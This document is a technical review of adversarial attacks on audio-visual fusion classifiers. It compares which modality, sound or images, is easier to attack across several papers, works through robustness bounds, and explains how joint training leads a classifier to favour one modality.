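The appendix of *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports results for variations of the attack. Perturbing one stream's features directly, instead of its input, reduces the verb accuracy of the classifier that concatenates the streams' features to at most 0.3%. A perturbation computed on a single-stream classifier, without knowledge of the fusion layers or the other inputs, reduces it to at most 1.5%.

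Attacks that aim for the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip are less damaging. They leave verb accuracy between 15.9% and 18.8%, and the share of clips with both verb and noun correct between 2.0% and 2.6%. Some of the surviving verbs may be coincidences, since a random clip will sometimes have the same verb as the clip under attack. (The appendix labels this experiment "untargeted", but its description is of a targeted attack.)

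The clean inputs were more useful in the paper's experiment on film reviews, where the classifier uses sound, video and text to decide whether an opinion is positive or negative. Its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% with the sound attacked, 51.2% with the video attacked and 39.5% with the text attacked. Accuracy near 50%, the level of random guessing, still means the attack often failed, because an untargeted attack that always worked would make the classifier pick the wrong label every time and bring accuracy to 0%.

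### How one stream outvotes another

With concatenation, the sound and the images add separate contributions, $W_a f_a$ and $W_v f_v$, to the label scores. Suppose that three labels have the following scores for the cello clip, with the constant $b$ at zero:

| | Cello | Violin | Trumpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, clean | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound, clean | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total, clean** | **7** | **3** | **0** |
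| Sound, attacked | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total, sound attacked** | **3** | **7** | **0** |

The attack changes the softmax output from a 98% probability for the cello on the clean clip to 98% for the violin. The image scores still put the cello 3 points ahead, but the sound scores now put the violin 7 points ahead.

Call a stream's lead for the true label over its rival its *margin*, written $m_a$ for the sound and $m_v$ for the images. The fused classifier is right about this pair of labels as long as

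$$m_a + m_v > 0 .$$

A sound-only attack cannot change $m_v$, which is 3 here, so it has to push $m_a$ below −3. The architecture does not prevent this, because Tian and Xu's audio network replaces negative responses with zero before the final pooling but sets no upper limit on the features. The only limits are the perturbation budget and how quickly the features change with the waveform.

The example also shows why the fused classifier falls between the two baselines. The clean sound margin is 1, so an attack on the sound has to lower it by just over 1 to fool a classifier that uses only these sound scores, and by just over 4 to fool the fused classifier, which also receives the clean images. No change to the sound could fool a classifier that used the images alone.

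A limit on each stream's contribution would change the outcome. Suppose each stream converts its scores to probabilities and the classifier then averages them. The images give the cello 0.94 and the violin 0.05. The attacked sound can give the violin at most 1, for an average of 0.52 against 0.47 for the cello. The attack can still succeed, but only if it makes the sound stream about 89% certain of the violin, or slightly more certain of the trumpet if that is the target.

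If the classifier also had a third stream, clean and as confident as the images, the cello's average probability would be at least 0.62 and the violin's at most 0.36, so no attack on the sound alone could succeed. If it averaged scores instead of probabilities, the two clean margins would add up to 6, and an attack could still succeed by pushing the sound margin below −6.

The averaging system on EPIC-Kitchens averages the streams' scores. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* compares this to a soft vote, but a stream's scores can be any size, so two clean streams are not guaranteed to outweigh an attacked one. If the system averaged probabilities instead, the clean streams would be guaranteed to outweigh the attacked one only on clips where they are confident enough, and with 126 possible verbs they may often not be.

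### A theorem about breakable clips

In 2022, Li and colleagues asserted (Theorem 1) that for at least one clip, an attack on one stream, either the sound or the images, can change the fused classifier's label. The perturbation it needs is no larger than the smallest one that changes the prediction of a classifier using that stream alone. For such a clip, the other stream provides no extra protection.

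In the proof, there are two possible labels, and the streams disagree about a clip. The sound favours the correct label by $s > 0$, the images favour the wrong one by $t > 0$, and the fused classifier adds the two. If $s < t$, the fused classifier is wrong without an attack. Otherwise, the attacker gradually increases the sound perturbation. As its size grows to $\epsilon_A$, the sound's lead for the correct label shrinks continuously from $s$ to 0, so the lead equals $t/2$ at some size below $\epsilon_A$. The fused classifier then favours the wrong label by $t - t/2 = t/2$.

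For example, if $s = 3$ and $t = 2$, the fused classifier favours the correct class by 1 before the attack. A perturbation that reduces the sound's lead from 3 to 1 makes the fused classifier favour the wrong class by 1, while a sound-only classifier would still be right. The fused classifier is easier to fool on this clip because the images already favoured the wrong class.

The theorem establishes only that at least one such clip exists, not how many there are, and its proof assumes that the clean images support the wrong label. The hope that a clean stream will protect the prediction concerns the opposite case, in which the images support the correct label. If they had favoured it by 2, the fused classifier would have started with a lead of 5, and the attacker would have had to change the sound scores more than for the sound-only classifier. The proof also assumes that the fused score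 is the sum of the two single-stream classifiers' scores, which need not hold for a network trained on both streams together.

Most of the errors that the attack causes on MIT-MUSIC cannot come from clips of the kind in the proof. The image-only classifier is wrong on 19 of the 104 test videos. Sound-only PGD reduces the number that the fused classifier gets right from 92 to 14, so it loses at least 78. Even if all 19 are among the lost videos, the image-only classifier labels the other 59 or more correctly. It only approximates the image half of the fused network, but 78 is far more than 19, so in most of the lost videos the attacked sound probably outweighed images that supported the right label.

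Li and colleagues present their own experiments as support for the theorem. On AudioSet, a sound-only attack lowers the fused classifier's mAP from 0.427 to 0.310, still well above the 0.183 of an attacked sound-only classifier. On Kinetics-Sounds, an image-only attack leaves 6.6% accuracy, while a sound-only attack lowers accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%, a net loss of about 14 validation clips. A single breakable clip is enough to satisfy the theorem, so it is consistent with both the near-total failure under the image attack and the small loss under the sound attack.

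## Is sound the easier stream to attack?

The best evidence that sound is easier to attack comes from Kinetics-Sounds. Yang and colleagues trained a fused classifier with one ResNet18 for the sound and another for the first, middle and last frames of each clip. They attacked one stream at a time with PGD, limiting the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 1.0 in either stream. The classifier labelled 64.3% of clean clips correctly. Attacking the images lowered this to 61.6%, a net loss of about 4% of the correct predictions. Attacking the sound lowered it to 11.0%, which means that at least 83% of the correct predictions became wrong.

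Other experiments, some of them on Kinetics-Sounds too, have found the images to be the weaker stream.

### One dataset, several training methods

Yang and colleagues' finding that sound is the weaker stream also held for three training methods meant to add robustness, over a range of attack budgets. The table below gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 1.0 for ordinary training, those three methods and three others. In the last two columns, the classifier receives only one stream, with no attack.

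| Training method | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Sound removed | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| mixup | 66.9 | 14.7 | 62.6 | 25.6 | 45.0 |
| feature separation | 62.7 | 31.4 | 57.6 | 23.9 | 46.6 |
| adversarial training | 65.6 | 36.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 15.7 | 65.6 | 43.0 | 48.3 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 32.7 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 56.0 |
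| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 46.4 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 54.7 |

Mixup trains on blends of two clips, while adversarial training uses clips that an attack has perturbed. Tian and Xu's defence, "feature separation", pushes the sound and image features apart and cleans them with features stored from the training set. Gradient Blending gives each stream its own training so that the network learns both. Yang and colleagues' own method, certifiable robust multi-modal training (CRMT), strengthens the stream that the classifier has learned less well.

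Attacking the sound lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy more than removing it does (to 11.0% rather than 23.0%), because an attack adds evidence for a wrong label. Removing the images, however, lowers accuracy to 48.0%, while attacking them lowers it only to 61.6%. An attacker with a large enough budget could blank out the frames, so the high accuracy under the image attack reflects the budget of 1.0 and would not last at larger budgets. The one-step attack, FGM, also lowers accuracy to exactly 61.6% when applied to the images. Extra steps help an attacker when the gradient changes between steps, so a perturbation of this size is probably too small to change the image network's gradient much.

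The claim about sound also concerns the size of the perturbation, and the joint attack gives some evidence on this. At a budget of 0.5, half the single-stream budget, joint PGD lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 37.5 points. The image-only attack at 1.0 lowers it by only 2.7 points, so most of the joint attack's effect presumably comes from the sound. If so, perturbing the sound at half the budget lowers accuracy more than ten times as much as perturbing the images at the full budget.

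The paper doesn't state the form of the sound input, the frame size or the scaling of either stream, so it is hard to judge how small these perturbations are. A ResNet18 normally takes a two-dimensional array, so the sound input is probably a spectrogram. Three colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels would have 451,584 values. A Euclidean budget of 1.0 spread evenly over them would change each value by about 0.0015, or 0.4 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same budget spread over a spectrogram of 400 by 64 entries would change each entry about four times as much. The experiment is good evidence that sound is easier to attack at equal Euclidean budgets after this preprocessing, but it doesn't establish that a viewer would notice the image attack sooner.

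### Transformers and newer models

Yang and colleagues also attacked a transformer whose layers let each stream influence the other's features. It was trained from scratch on VGGSound with one frame per clip. Its accuracy is 22.8% under PGD on the sound and 43.1% under PGD on the images. A version trained with part of the CRMT procedure reaches 47.1% on clean clips, 23.7% with the sound attacked and 42.8% with the images attacked. Sound is again the easier stream to attack. VGGSound's labels name sound events, though, so one would expect a classifier trained on them to depend heavily on the soundtrack.

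Their remaining results don't show which stream is easier to attack. On VGGSound with two ResNet18s, they report only joint attacks on both streams, and PGD lowers accuracy from 49.6% to 5.6%. They also give no single-stream figures for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet photos, whose accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds falls from 67.9% to 8.7% under joint PGD. The inputs for their third main dataset, UCF101, are frames and optical flow, with no sound.

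In later work on multimodal models, *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that identical attacks in feature space do different amounts of damage through different streams, and that an attack becomes stronger by concentrating on the more susceptible ones. An attacker can use the gradient to decide how to divide a perturbation between streams. Suppose sound and images share a single Euclidean budget and the loss is linear. The best perturbation is then proportional to the gradient, so if the gradient is three times as long for the sound as for the images, nine tenths of the squared budget goes to the sound. Comparing perturbations of features avoids comparing pixels with waveform samples, but the scale of features also differs between encoders.

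*SoundBreak* reports success rates of up to 96% for sound-only attacks on models that combine sound, video and language but are not event classifiers. The most successful attacks targeted the features inside the encoders. These results show that attacking the sound alone can be enough, but the study did not test image-only attacks, so it does not show that they would be harder.

### One design on two datasets

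In 2022, Li and colleagues attacked the same design of fused classifier on AudioSet and Kinetics-Sounds. Its audio network combines convolution with self-attention, and its video network uses convolutional filters for space and time, followed by a transformer. They limited the perturbation in each stream to a Euclidean norm of 0.1.

On AudioSet, attacking only the sound lowers mAP from 0.427 to 0.310, a 27% loss, while attacking only the images lowers it to 0.339, a 21% loss. Sound is therefore slightly easier to attack, though Li and colleagues describe the two streams as roughly on par. The area under the ROC curve (the probability that a clip containing an event gets a higher score for it than a clip without it) also falls more under the sound attack. It drops from 0.971 to 0.940, compared with 0.954 under the image attack. The evaluation set's 20,126 clips limit sampling error, but the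 paper reports no repeated training runs, and another run could well change a difference this small.

Attacking both streams lowers mAP by 0.245, to 0.182. This drop is larger than the sum of the drops from attacking each stream alone, which is 0.205. When only one stream is attacked, the clean one therefore seems to make up for some of the damage.

On Kinetics-Sounds, the images are the easier stream to attack, the reverse of the AudioSet result. Attacking the images lowers accuracy from 86.5% to 6.6%, while attacking the sound lowers it only to 85.6%. Attacking both lowers it to 5.0%, just 1.6 points below the image attack alone. The switch from mAP to accuracy does not explain the contrast with AudioSet, since mAP on Kinetics-Sounds also falls much further under the image attack (from 0.853 to 0.541) than under the sound attack (to 0.851).

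A sound budget of 0.1 can do harm. On AudioSet, it lowers a sound-only classifier's mAP from 0.383 on clean clips to 0.183. Li and colleagues prepared both datasets in a similar way, so the effect on Kinetics-Sounds is most likely tiny because the fused classifier there hardly uses the sound. They also say that a sound-only classifier performed too poorly on Kinetics-Sounds to include, though they give no figure.

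Their explanation is that the dominant task is recognising sounds in AudioSet and recognising visible actions in Kinetics-Sounds. This fits their two results, but they did not test it, for instance by removing one stream at a time. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' classifier learned the same kind of action labels but depended mostly on the sound.

### Images as the weaker stream

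In Tian and Xu's concatenating classifier, the images are easier to attack than the sound on all three datasets under FGSM, PGD and MIM. Some of the differences are small, such as 4 of 104 test videos on MIT-MUSIC and 20 of 402 on AVE under MIM at a budget of 0.06.

The gap also depends on the budget. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.12, attacking the sound leaves accuracy 18.3 points higher than attacking the images on Kinetics-Sounds, and 25.0 points higher on MIT-MUSIC. At a budget of 0.06, these gaps shrink to 10.1 and 6.7 points. The gap also narrows at the smaller budget under MIM.

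This makes results at 0.06 or 0.12 weak evidence about small perturbations, which are the subject of the claim. Sound need not become the weaker stream at still smaller budgets, because the two accuracies are equal when there is no perturbation, so any gap between them has to close as the budget approaches zero. The fusion method also matters. On MIT-MUSIC at 0.06, FGSM does more damage through the sound than through the images if the classifier sums the features instead of concatenating them.

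Very strong attacks can also hide a difference between streams. On EPIC-Kitchens, an attack on any one of the three inputs removed nearly all verb accuracy, so these results don't show which input would fail first under a weaker attack.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a Kinetics-Sounds classifier depends on each stream by masking parts of its input, without an adversarial attack. The classifier adds the features from two older convolutional networks, a VGG for the images and an AlexNet for the sound. The experiment masks randomly chosen parts of a clip, up to 30% of its duration, in the images, the sound or both. For the same masked share, masking the images lowers accuracy more than masking the sound, by a margin of 12.3%. Masking both streams at the same moments lowers accuracy more than masking them at different moments, presumably because the classifier can use one stream while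 the other is masked. With less than 20% masked, accuracy stays at 50% or higher.

Masking removes evidence for the right label without adding evidence for a wrong one. The 12.3% margin therefore measures how much the classifier uses the images, but it doesn't show how small a perturbation to either stream would mislead the classifier. Zhang and colleagues' main attack experiments don't compare the two streams in this way because they perturb both together.

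### The measurements side by side

Numbers are accuracy in per cent, except for AudioSet, where they are mAP. The results from Yang and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are for PGD attacks. Those from Tian and Xu are for MIM attacks, with the same budget for every dataset and both streams.

| Work and dataset | Sound input; image input | Networks and pretraining | Norm and budget | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Both attacked |
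|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds, 31 classes | probably spectrogram; three frames | two ResNet18s, pretraining not stated | $\ell_2$, 1.0 (both: 0.5) | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 | 26.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, VGGSound, 309 classes | not stated; one frame | transformer, from scratch, part of CRMT | $\ell_2$, 1.0 (both: 0.5) | 47.1 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 34.0 |
| Li and colleagues, AudioSet, 527 classes | mel filter-bank energies; video | convolution and attention for each stream, pretraining not stated | $\ell_2$, 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.310 | 0.339 | 0.182 |
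| Li and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds, 34 classes | as for AudioSet | as for AudioSet | $\ell_2$, 0.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Tian and Xu, Kinetics-Sounds, 27 classes | waveform; one frame | 1-D convolutions; pretrained ResNet18 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| Tian and Xu, MIT-MUSIC, 11 classes | waveform; one frame | as above | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.5 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
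| Tian and Xu, AVE, 28 classes | waveform; one frame | as above | $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 70.4 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds, 27 classes | not stated; frames | AlexNet; VGG; pretraining not stated | no attack; masks up to 30% of the clip | – | smaller loss (masked) | loss larger by 12.3% (masked) | – |

### Opposite rankings on Kinetics-Sounds

Several differences between the experiments could explain why Kinetics-Sounds yields opposite rankings, but most of them fit the results poorly.

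The difference in class lists is too small to explain the gap between the two results, unless training on the extra classes somehow changed how the whole network works. If the 31 classes used by Yang and colleagues are all among the 34 used by Li and colleagues, and all classes are about the same size, the three extra classes hold about 9% of the clips. Even if Li and colleagues' classifier got all of those right under the sound attack, it would need an accuracy of about 84% on the shared classes to reach 85.6% overall, while Yang and colleagues' classifier gets 11.0%.

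The ranking doesn't follow the form of the sound input either. The images are weaker in experiments with waveforms (Tian and Xu) and spectral energies (Li and colleagues), while the experiment in which sound is weaker probably also used spectrograms. The ranking doesn't follow the number of frames, since the images are weaker with a single frame and with a whole video, but stronger with three frames. The choice of norm alone can't explain the ranking, since Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used the Euclidean norm. Any of these choices could still affect the size of the gap, but measuring that effect would require changing one of them and keeping the rest fixed.

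The quality of the visual network fits the results better. Tian and Xu started from a pretrained ResNet18, and on Kinetics-Sounds their image-only classifier classifies nearly twice as many clips correctly as their sound-only one. With their video network, Li and colleagues reached a fused accuracy of 86.5%, the highest of the three. Networks of this type often begin with weights from Kinetics or a larger video collection. If theirs did, it may have been trained on many of these actions, or even the same videos, before training on Kinetics-Sounds began.

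By contrast, the ordinary classifier of Yang and colleagues gets only 23.0% right from the images alone. Their appendix mentions a pretrained ResNet18 for UCF101, but the only pretrained network it reports for Kinetics-Sounds is the transformer. If the image network started from random weights, about 22,000 clips may have been too few for the classifier to learn to use the frames well in joint training, leading it to depend on the sound. This is a conjecture based on three experiments that also differ in many other ways. Training the same classifier with and without pretrained image weights, then attacking each stream of both versions, would test it directly.

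Yang and colleagues tested whether the ordinary classifier still depends more on sound when its networks are changed. They removed each stream in turn instead of attacking it. With ResNet34s in place of the ResNet18s, the classifier gets 24.7% right without the sound and 45.3% without the images. With a transformer for the sound and a ResNet18 for the images, it gets 27.0% right without the sound and 33.9% without the images. Removing the sound lowers accuracy more in both cases, although the difference is much smaller with the transformer.

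The comparison of training methods also tests how much a classifier's dependence on a stream explains its vulnerability to attacks on that stream. Removing the sound lowers the ordinary classifier's score by 41.3 points, and removing the images lowers it by 16.3. After CRMT training, removing the sound lowers the score by 16.7 points and removing the images lowers it by 19.8, so the classifier now depends slightly more on the images. Yet attacking the sound still lowers the score by 43.1 points, while attacking the images lowers it by only 7.6.

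Dependence on the sound therefore can't be the only reason the sound attack works better in this experiment. The sound network's features must also change more than the image network's under a perturbation of the same Euclidean length, either because the network is more sensitive or because of how the inputs are scaled. Adversarial training also supports this explanation, since it raises accuracy under the sound attack from 11.0% to 36.9% but accuracy without the sound only from 23.0% to 26.2%.

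Scaling remains the least understood of the differences. On a 224 by 224 pixel frame, Tian and Xu's image budget allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length about 23 times what Yang and colleagues allow. A perturbation that large might well defeat the image stream in Yang and colleagues' classifier too, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

Li and colleagues' image budget is harder to reconcile with the others. It is a tenth of Yang and colleagues' budget, yet the attack lowers accuracy by 79.9 points, compared with 2.7 in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Neither paper states how it scales pixels, so part of the contradiction may be only a difference in units. If the scaling is the same, Li and colleagues' video network must be far more sensitive than Yang and colleagues' image network.

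## Why would a fused classifier be more sensitive to one stream?

A perturbation of a given size does more damage when added to the sound than to the images if the sound features change faster with their input, or if the final layer gives them more weight. Yang and colleagues formalize this for classifiers like the one in the cello example, which concatenate two feature vectors and compute the label scores with one linear layer. They derive a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes the label, and connect this bound to the tendency of joint training to favour one stream.

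### Margins, integration factors and Lipschitz constants

Take a clip with the true label $y$, "cello", and a rival label $j$, "violin". The fused classifier's lead for the cello is

$$N = z_y - z_j = \underbrace{(W_{a,y}-W_{a,j})\,f_a}_{m_a} + \underbrace{(W_{v,y}-W_{v,j})\,f_v}_{m_v} + \beta ,$$

where $\beta = b_y - b_j$ is the difference between the two constants. The terms $m_a$ and $m_v$ are the streams' separate leads, which the example of the outvoted frames called margins. Yang and colleagues split each of them into two factors and use the word *margin* for only one:

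$$m_a = c_a\,\zeta_a, \qquad c_a = \|W_{a,y}-W_{a,j}\|_2, \qquad \zeta_a = \frac{(W_{a,y}-W_{a,j})\,f_a}{\|W_{a,y}-W_{a,j}\|_2}.$$

The margin $\zeta_a$ is the distance, in the space of sound features, from the clip to the boundary where the sound favours neither label. It is negative if the sound favours the violin. The *integration factor* $c_a$ is the weight of that margin in the fused decision, so if $\zeta_a$ falls by 1, the fused lead falls by $c_a$.

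The *Lipschitz constant* $\tau_a$ limits how fast the margin can change with the input. It is the smallest number for which

$$|\zeta_a(x_a) - \zeta_a(x_a+\delta_a)| \le \tau_a\,\|\delta_a\|_2$$

holds for the perturbations under consideration. With $\tau_a = 3$, a sound perturbation of length 0.1 can change the margin by at most 0.3. The product $\eta_a = c_a\tau_a$ is the sound's *vulnerability indicator*, the most that the fused lead can fall per unit of sound perturbation. The images have their own $c_v$, $\zeta_v$, $\tau_v$ and $\eta_v$.

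### The lower bound

Suppose that a perturbation reduces the lead to zero, so that the cello and the violin tie. Since $\beta$ is the same for every clip, the whole loss of $N$ must come from the two margins:

$$N = c_a\big[\zeta_a(x_a)-\zeta_a(x_a+\delta_a)\big] + c_v\big[\zeta_v(x_v)-\zeta_v(x_v+\delta_v)\big].$$

Each bracket is at most the Lipschitz constant times the length of the perturbation, so

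$$N \le \eta_a\|\delta_a\|_2 + \eta_v\|\delta_v\|_2 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}$ times the length of the two perturbations taken as one vector. Dividing gives the bound for a joint attack:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_a\|_2^2+\|\delta_v\|_2^2} \;\ge\; \frac{N}{\sqrt{\eta_a^2+\eta_v^2}} .$$

For a single-stream attack, one of the perturbations is zero, and the same inequality gives

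$$\|\delta_a\|_2 \ge \frac{N}{\eta_a} \quad\text{(sound only)}, \qquad \|\delta_v\|_2 \ge \frac{N}{\eta_v} \quad\text{(images only)}.$$

The published proof also shows that the smallest successful perturbation doesn't raise either margin, but the bound follows without that step.

The two single-stream bounds have the same numerator, $N$, so which bound is smaller depends only on the indicators. If training leaves the image stream with a small margin, $N$ is smaller and both bounds fall by the same proportion.

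Each bound concerns only one rival label, so guaranteeing that the classifier keeps the label "cello" requires computing the bound for every other instrument and taking the smallest. The label with the second-highest score on the clean clip doesn't necessarily give the smallest bound, because the classifier may be more sensitive to changes that favour a lower-scoring label.

A lower bound also doesn't guarantee that an attack of that size succeeds. If the bounds are 0.84 for sound and 4.75 for images, the smallest successful perturbations could still be 8 and 5, which would make the images easier to attack. The bounds would be exact if both encoders were linear, since the attacker could then move the input along the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the smallest successful perturbations can be much larger than the bounds.

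### A worked example

Let the margins be 2 for the sound and 1 for the images, the integration factors 1.5 and 0.8, the Lipschitz constants 3 and 1, and $\beta$ zero. Then

$$N = 1.5\cdot 2 + 0.8\cdot 1 = 3.8, \qquad \eta_a = 1.5\cdot 3 = 4.5, \qquad \eta_v = 0.8\cdot 1 = 0.8 .$$

If the sound is stored at ten times the scale and the first audio layer is adjusted to keep the scores the same, one unit of sound input changes the margin a tenth as much. $\tau_a$ therefore falls from 3 to 0.3.

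| Smallest perturbation not ruled out | Sound only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| original units | 0.84 | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| sound at ten times the scale | 8.44 | 4.75 | 4.14 |

In the original units, sound has a much lower bound than the images, and giving the attacker access to the images too lowers it only from 0.84 to 0.83. Yang and colleagues use this case, in which one indicator is far larger than the other, to explain why attacking one stream can be nearly enough. After the change of units, the images have the lower bound, although nothing physical has changed.

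The inequality before the Cauchy–Schwarz step avoids this problem. With separate budgets $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$, no attack can make the violin overtake the cello as long as

$$N > \eta_a\epsilon_a + \eta_v\epsilon_v .$$

By changing the sound, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most $\eta_a\epsilon_a$, whatever the input units. A budget of 0.2 in the original units is 2 in the new units, and $4.5\cdot 0.2 = 0.45\cdot 2 = 0.9$. Comparing $\eta_a\epsilon_a$ with $\eta_v\epsilon_v$ would be fair if each budget were set at the detection threshold for its stream. The inequality also holds for the maximum norm if the Lipschitz constants use that norm too.

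### Reliance and fragility

Yang and colleagues reason that a fused classifier gives its preferred stream a larger integration factor, which amplifies any change in that stream's margin. But the integration factor alone is a poor measure of preference because it depends on the size of the features. If we double the sound features and halve their weights, the scores stay the same, but $c_a$ halves while $\zeta_a$ and $\tau_a$ double. In a classifier that sums the features, both streams share the same weights, so $c_a$ and $c_v$ are equal even if the classifier relies much more on one stream.

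Two other quantities don't have this defect. One is the stream's share of the lead, $s_a = m_a/N$, which measures reliance. The other is $r_a = \zeta_a/\tau_a$, the size of perturbation that the sound margin is certain to withstand before it reaches zero. A small $r_a$ means that the sound stream is fragile by itself. When both margins are positive and $\beta$ is zero, the sound-only bound is simply

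$$\frac{N}{\eta_a} = \frac{r_a}{s_a} .$$

In the example, the sound supplies 79% of the lead and can withstand 0.67, so its bound is $0.67/0.79$, or about 0.84. The images supply 21% and can withstand 1.00, which gives a bound of 4.75. The image bound is 5.6 times the sound bound because the classifier relies 3.75 times as much on the sound, and the sound is 1.5 times as fragile.

A stream that contributes little can also be the easier one to attack. Suppose the sound supplies a fifth of the lead but can withstand a perturbation of only 0.1, while the images supply four fifths and can withstand 1. The bounds are then 0.5 for the sound and 1.25 for the images.

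Yang and colleagues' experiments on a classifier for Food101, a dataset that pairs pictures of food with text, show the difference. Removing the text lowered the classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 5.0%, while removing the picture lowered it only to 78.3%, so the classifier evidently relied on the text. Yet a PGD attack on the picture lowered accuracy to 72.8%, more than twice the drop caused by removing the picture.

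### How training produces a preference

*Modality preference* is a fused classifier's greater reliance on one stream, acquired in training. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, trace it to an error term that the two streams share. For one clip, the gradient of the loss with respect to the sound weights is

$$\nabla_{W_a}\mathcal{L} = (p - e_y)\, f_a^{\top},$$

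and the gradient for the sound encoder contains the same factor $p - e_y$. Suppose that a sound-only classifier, early in training, gives the cello a probability of 0.2. Its error on the true label is then −0.8. In a fused classifier whose images have already raised the cello's probability to 0.95, the error is only −0.05, so that entry pushes the sound weights a sixteenth as hard. The stream that lowers the loss sooner leaves the other with little error to learn from, and training can end before the second stream has learned much.

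Peng and colleagues tested how well each encoder in a fused classifier had been trained on VGGSound, a dataset of sound events. They took the two encoders out of the trained classifier, froze them and trained a new single-stream classifier on the features of each. Both encoders did worse than ones trained alone, and the visual encoder's accuracy dropped more. That fits a dataset where sound is more informative than images, as a sound-only classifier reaches 44.3% accuracy and an image-only classifier 31.0%. The fused classifier still did better than either, with 49.1%, so a classifier can score well overall even when one of its encoders is badly trained. On CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking with different emotions, the fused classifier reached 51.7%, below the 52.5% of sound alone.

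Their remedy slows down the leading stream. At each training step, it adds up the probabilities that each stream's own scores give to the correct labels. If the sound's total is $\rho$ times the images' total, and $\rho$ is above 1, it multiplies the sound encoder's gradient by $1-\tanh(\alpha\rho)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2$, the sound encoder learns at about a quarter of its normal rate. The full method, which also adds random noise to the gradients, raises accuracy on CREMA-D from 51.7% to 61.9%.

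This gain is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because adding the noise also helps, and the noise treats both streams alike. The noise without rebalancing gave 60.2%, and rebalancing without the noise gave 59.0%. Even with the full method, neither encoder matched one trained alone.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) had earlier proposed a different explanation, overfitting, in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* On Kinetics, a dataset of 400 human actions, their image-only network reached 72.6% accuracy, but the network that also used sound reached 71.4%. The combined network could have matched the image-only network by giving the sound a weight of zero, but training didn't lead to that solution. The combined network had a lower training error but a higher validation error than the image-only network, and the sound-only network overfitted most. Because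 the streams begin to overfit at different times, no single training schedule suits both.

Wang and colleagues designed Gradient Blending for this problem. It adds a separate classifier and loss for each stream, and gives a loss more weight if training on it improves validation results and much less weight if it widens the gap between training and validation results. The method raised accuracy to 75.8%. Standard measures against overfitting helped far less. With dropout, the best of them, the fused network was only 0.3 points more accurate than the image-only network.

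Peng and colleagues describe the weaker stream as having learned too little, while Wang and colleagues describe it as having partly memorised the training clips. Both explanations can be true, and either problem could leave the stream with small margins on new clips.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network relies on each stream. Their *conditional utilization rate* is the fraction of accuracy that one branch of the network loses when it no longer receives information from the other stream. In a hand-gesture classifier, the rate was 0.63 for depth images given colour images, but 0.01 for colour given depth. They call such training greedy and propose that the network comes to rely on whichever stream it can learn from fastest.

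As a control, Wu and colleagues trained networks on two copies of the same input, with different learning rates and random starting weights. Over many runs, the average difference between the two utilization rates was close to zero. With two different inputs, it was between 0.1 and 0.4 on the three datasets. A consistent preference therefore comes from what the streams contain, not from an accidental advantage of one branch.

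Their most extreme case uses handwritten digits. One input shows the digit in colour and the other shows it in grey. The colour matches the digit's label in the training set but mostly doesn't in the validation set. A network given only the grey image reaches 99% accuracy, while the fused network reaches 45%, presumably because colour was quicker to learn than shape. These experiments are only indirect evidence for the same explanation in audio-visual classifiers, because none of them includes sound and the networks exchange information between the streams in their middle layers.

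Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that joint training can produce a preference for one stream in a simplified model with one-layer encoders and summed features. For each class, they track how well the best neuron in each encoder matches the feature that identifies the class. Early in training, this match grows in proportion to its current size raised to a power of at least two, so a small head start becomes a large one. For example, if the match starts at 0.011 for one stream and 0.010 for the other, and each grows in proportion to its square, the second has reached only 0.10 when the first reaches 1. By then the first stream has begun to lower the loss, and the second hardly improves until training is almost over.

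The head start depends partly on each stream's signal strength and partly on the random starting weights, so even a much weaker stream has some chance of dominating for a given class. The preferred stream can also vary between classes. Peng and colleagues give wind as an event where sound dominates and drawing a picture as one where the images do. If chance acts separately on each class, its effects should mostly average out over the 31 classes of Kinetics-Sounds, so chance is unlikely to explain the opposite rankings on that dataset.

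Later work has mostly refined the remedies. In *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) also randomly drop the dominant stream's features during training, with a probability that depends on how far ahead that stream is. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) reports that the dominant stream determines both the direction and the size of the updates. Its method computes the gradient with one stream at a time and pulls the joint update towards a weighted average of the results.

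These studies measure accuracy on clean inputs, but Yang and colleagues report some results from Kinetics-Sounds on whether a more balanced classifier also withstands an attack. The attack is PGD on the sound, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | Sound removed | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 |
| gradient modulation (Peng and colleagues) | 65.1 | 20.7 | 11.6 |
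| Prototypical Modal Rebalance | 68.9 | 31.5 | 15.2 |
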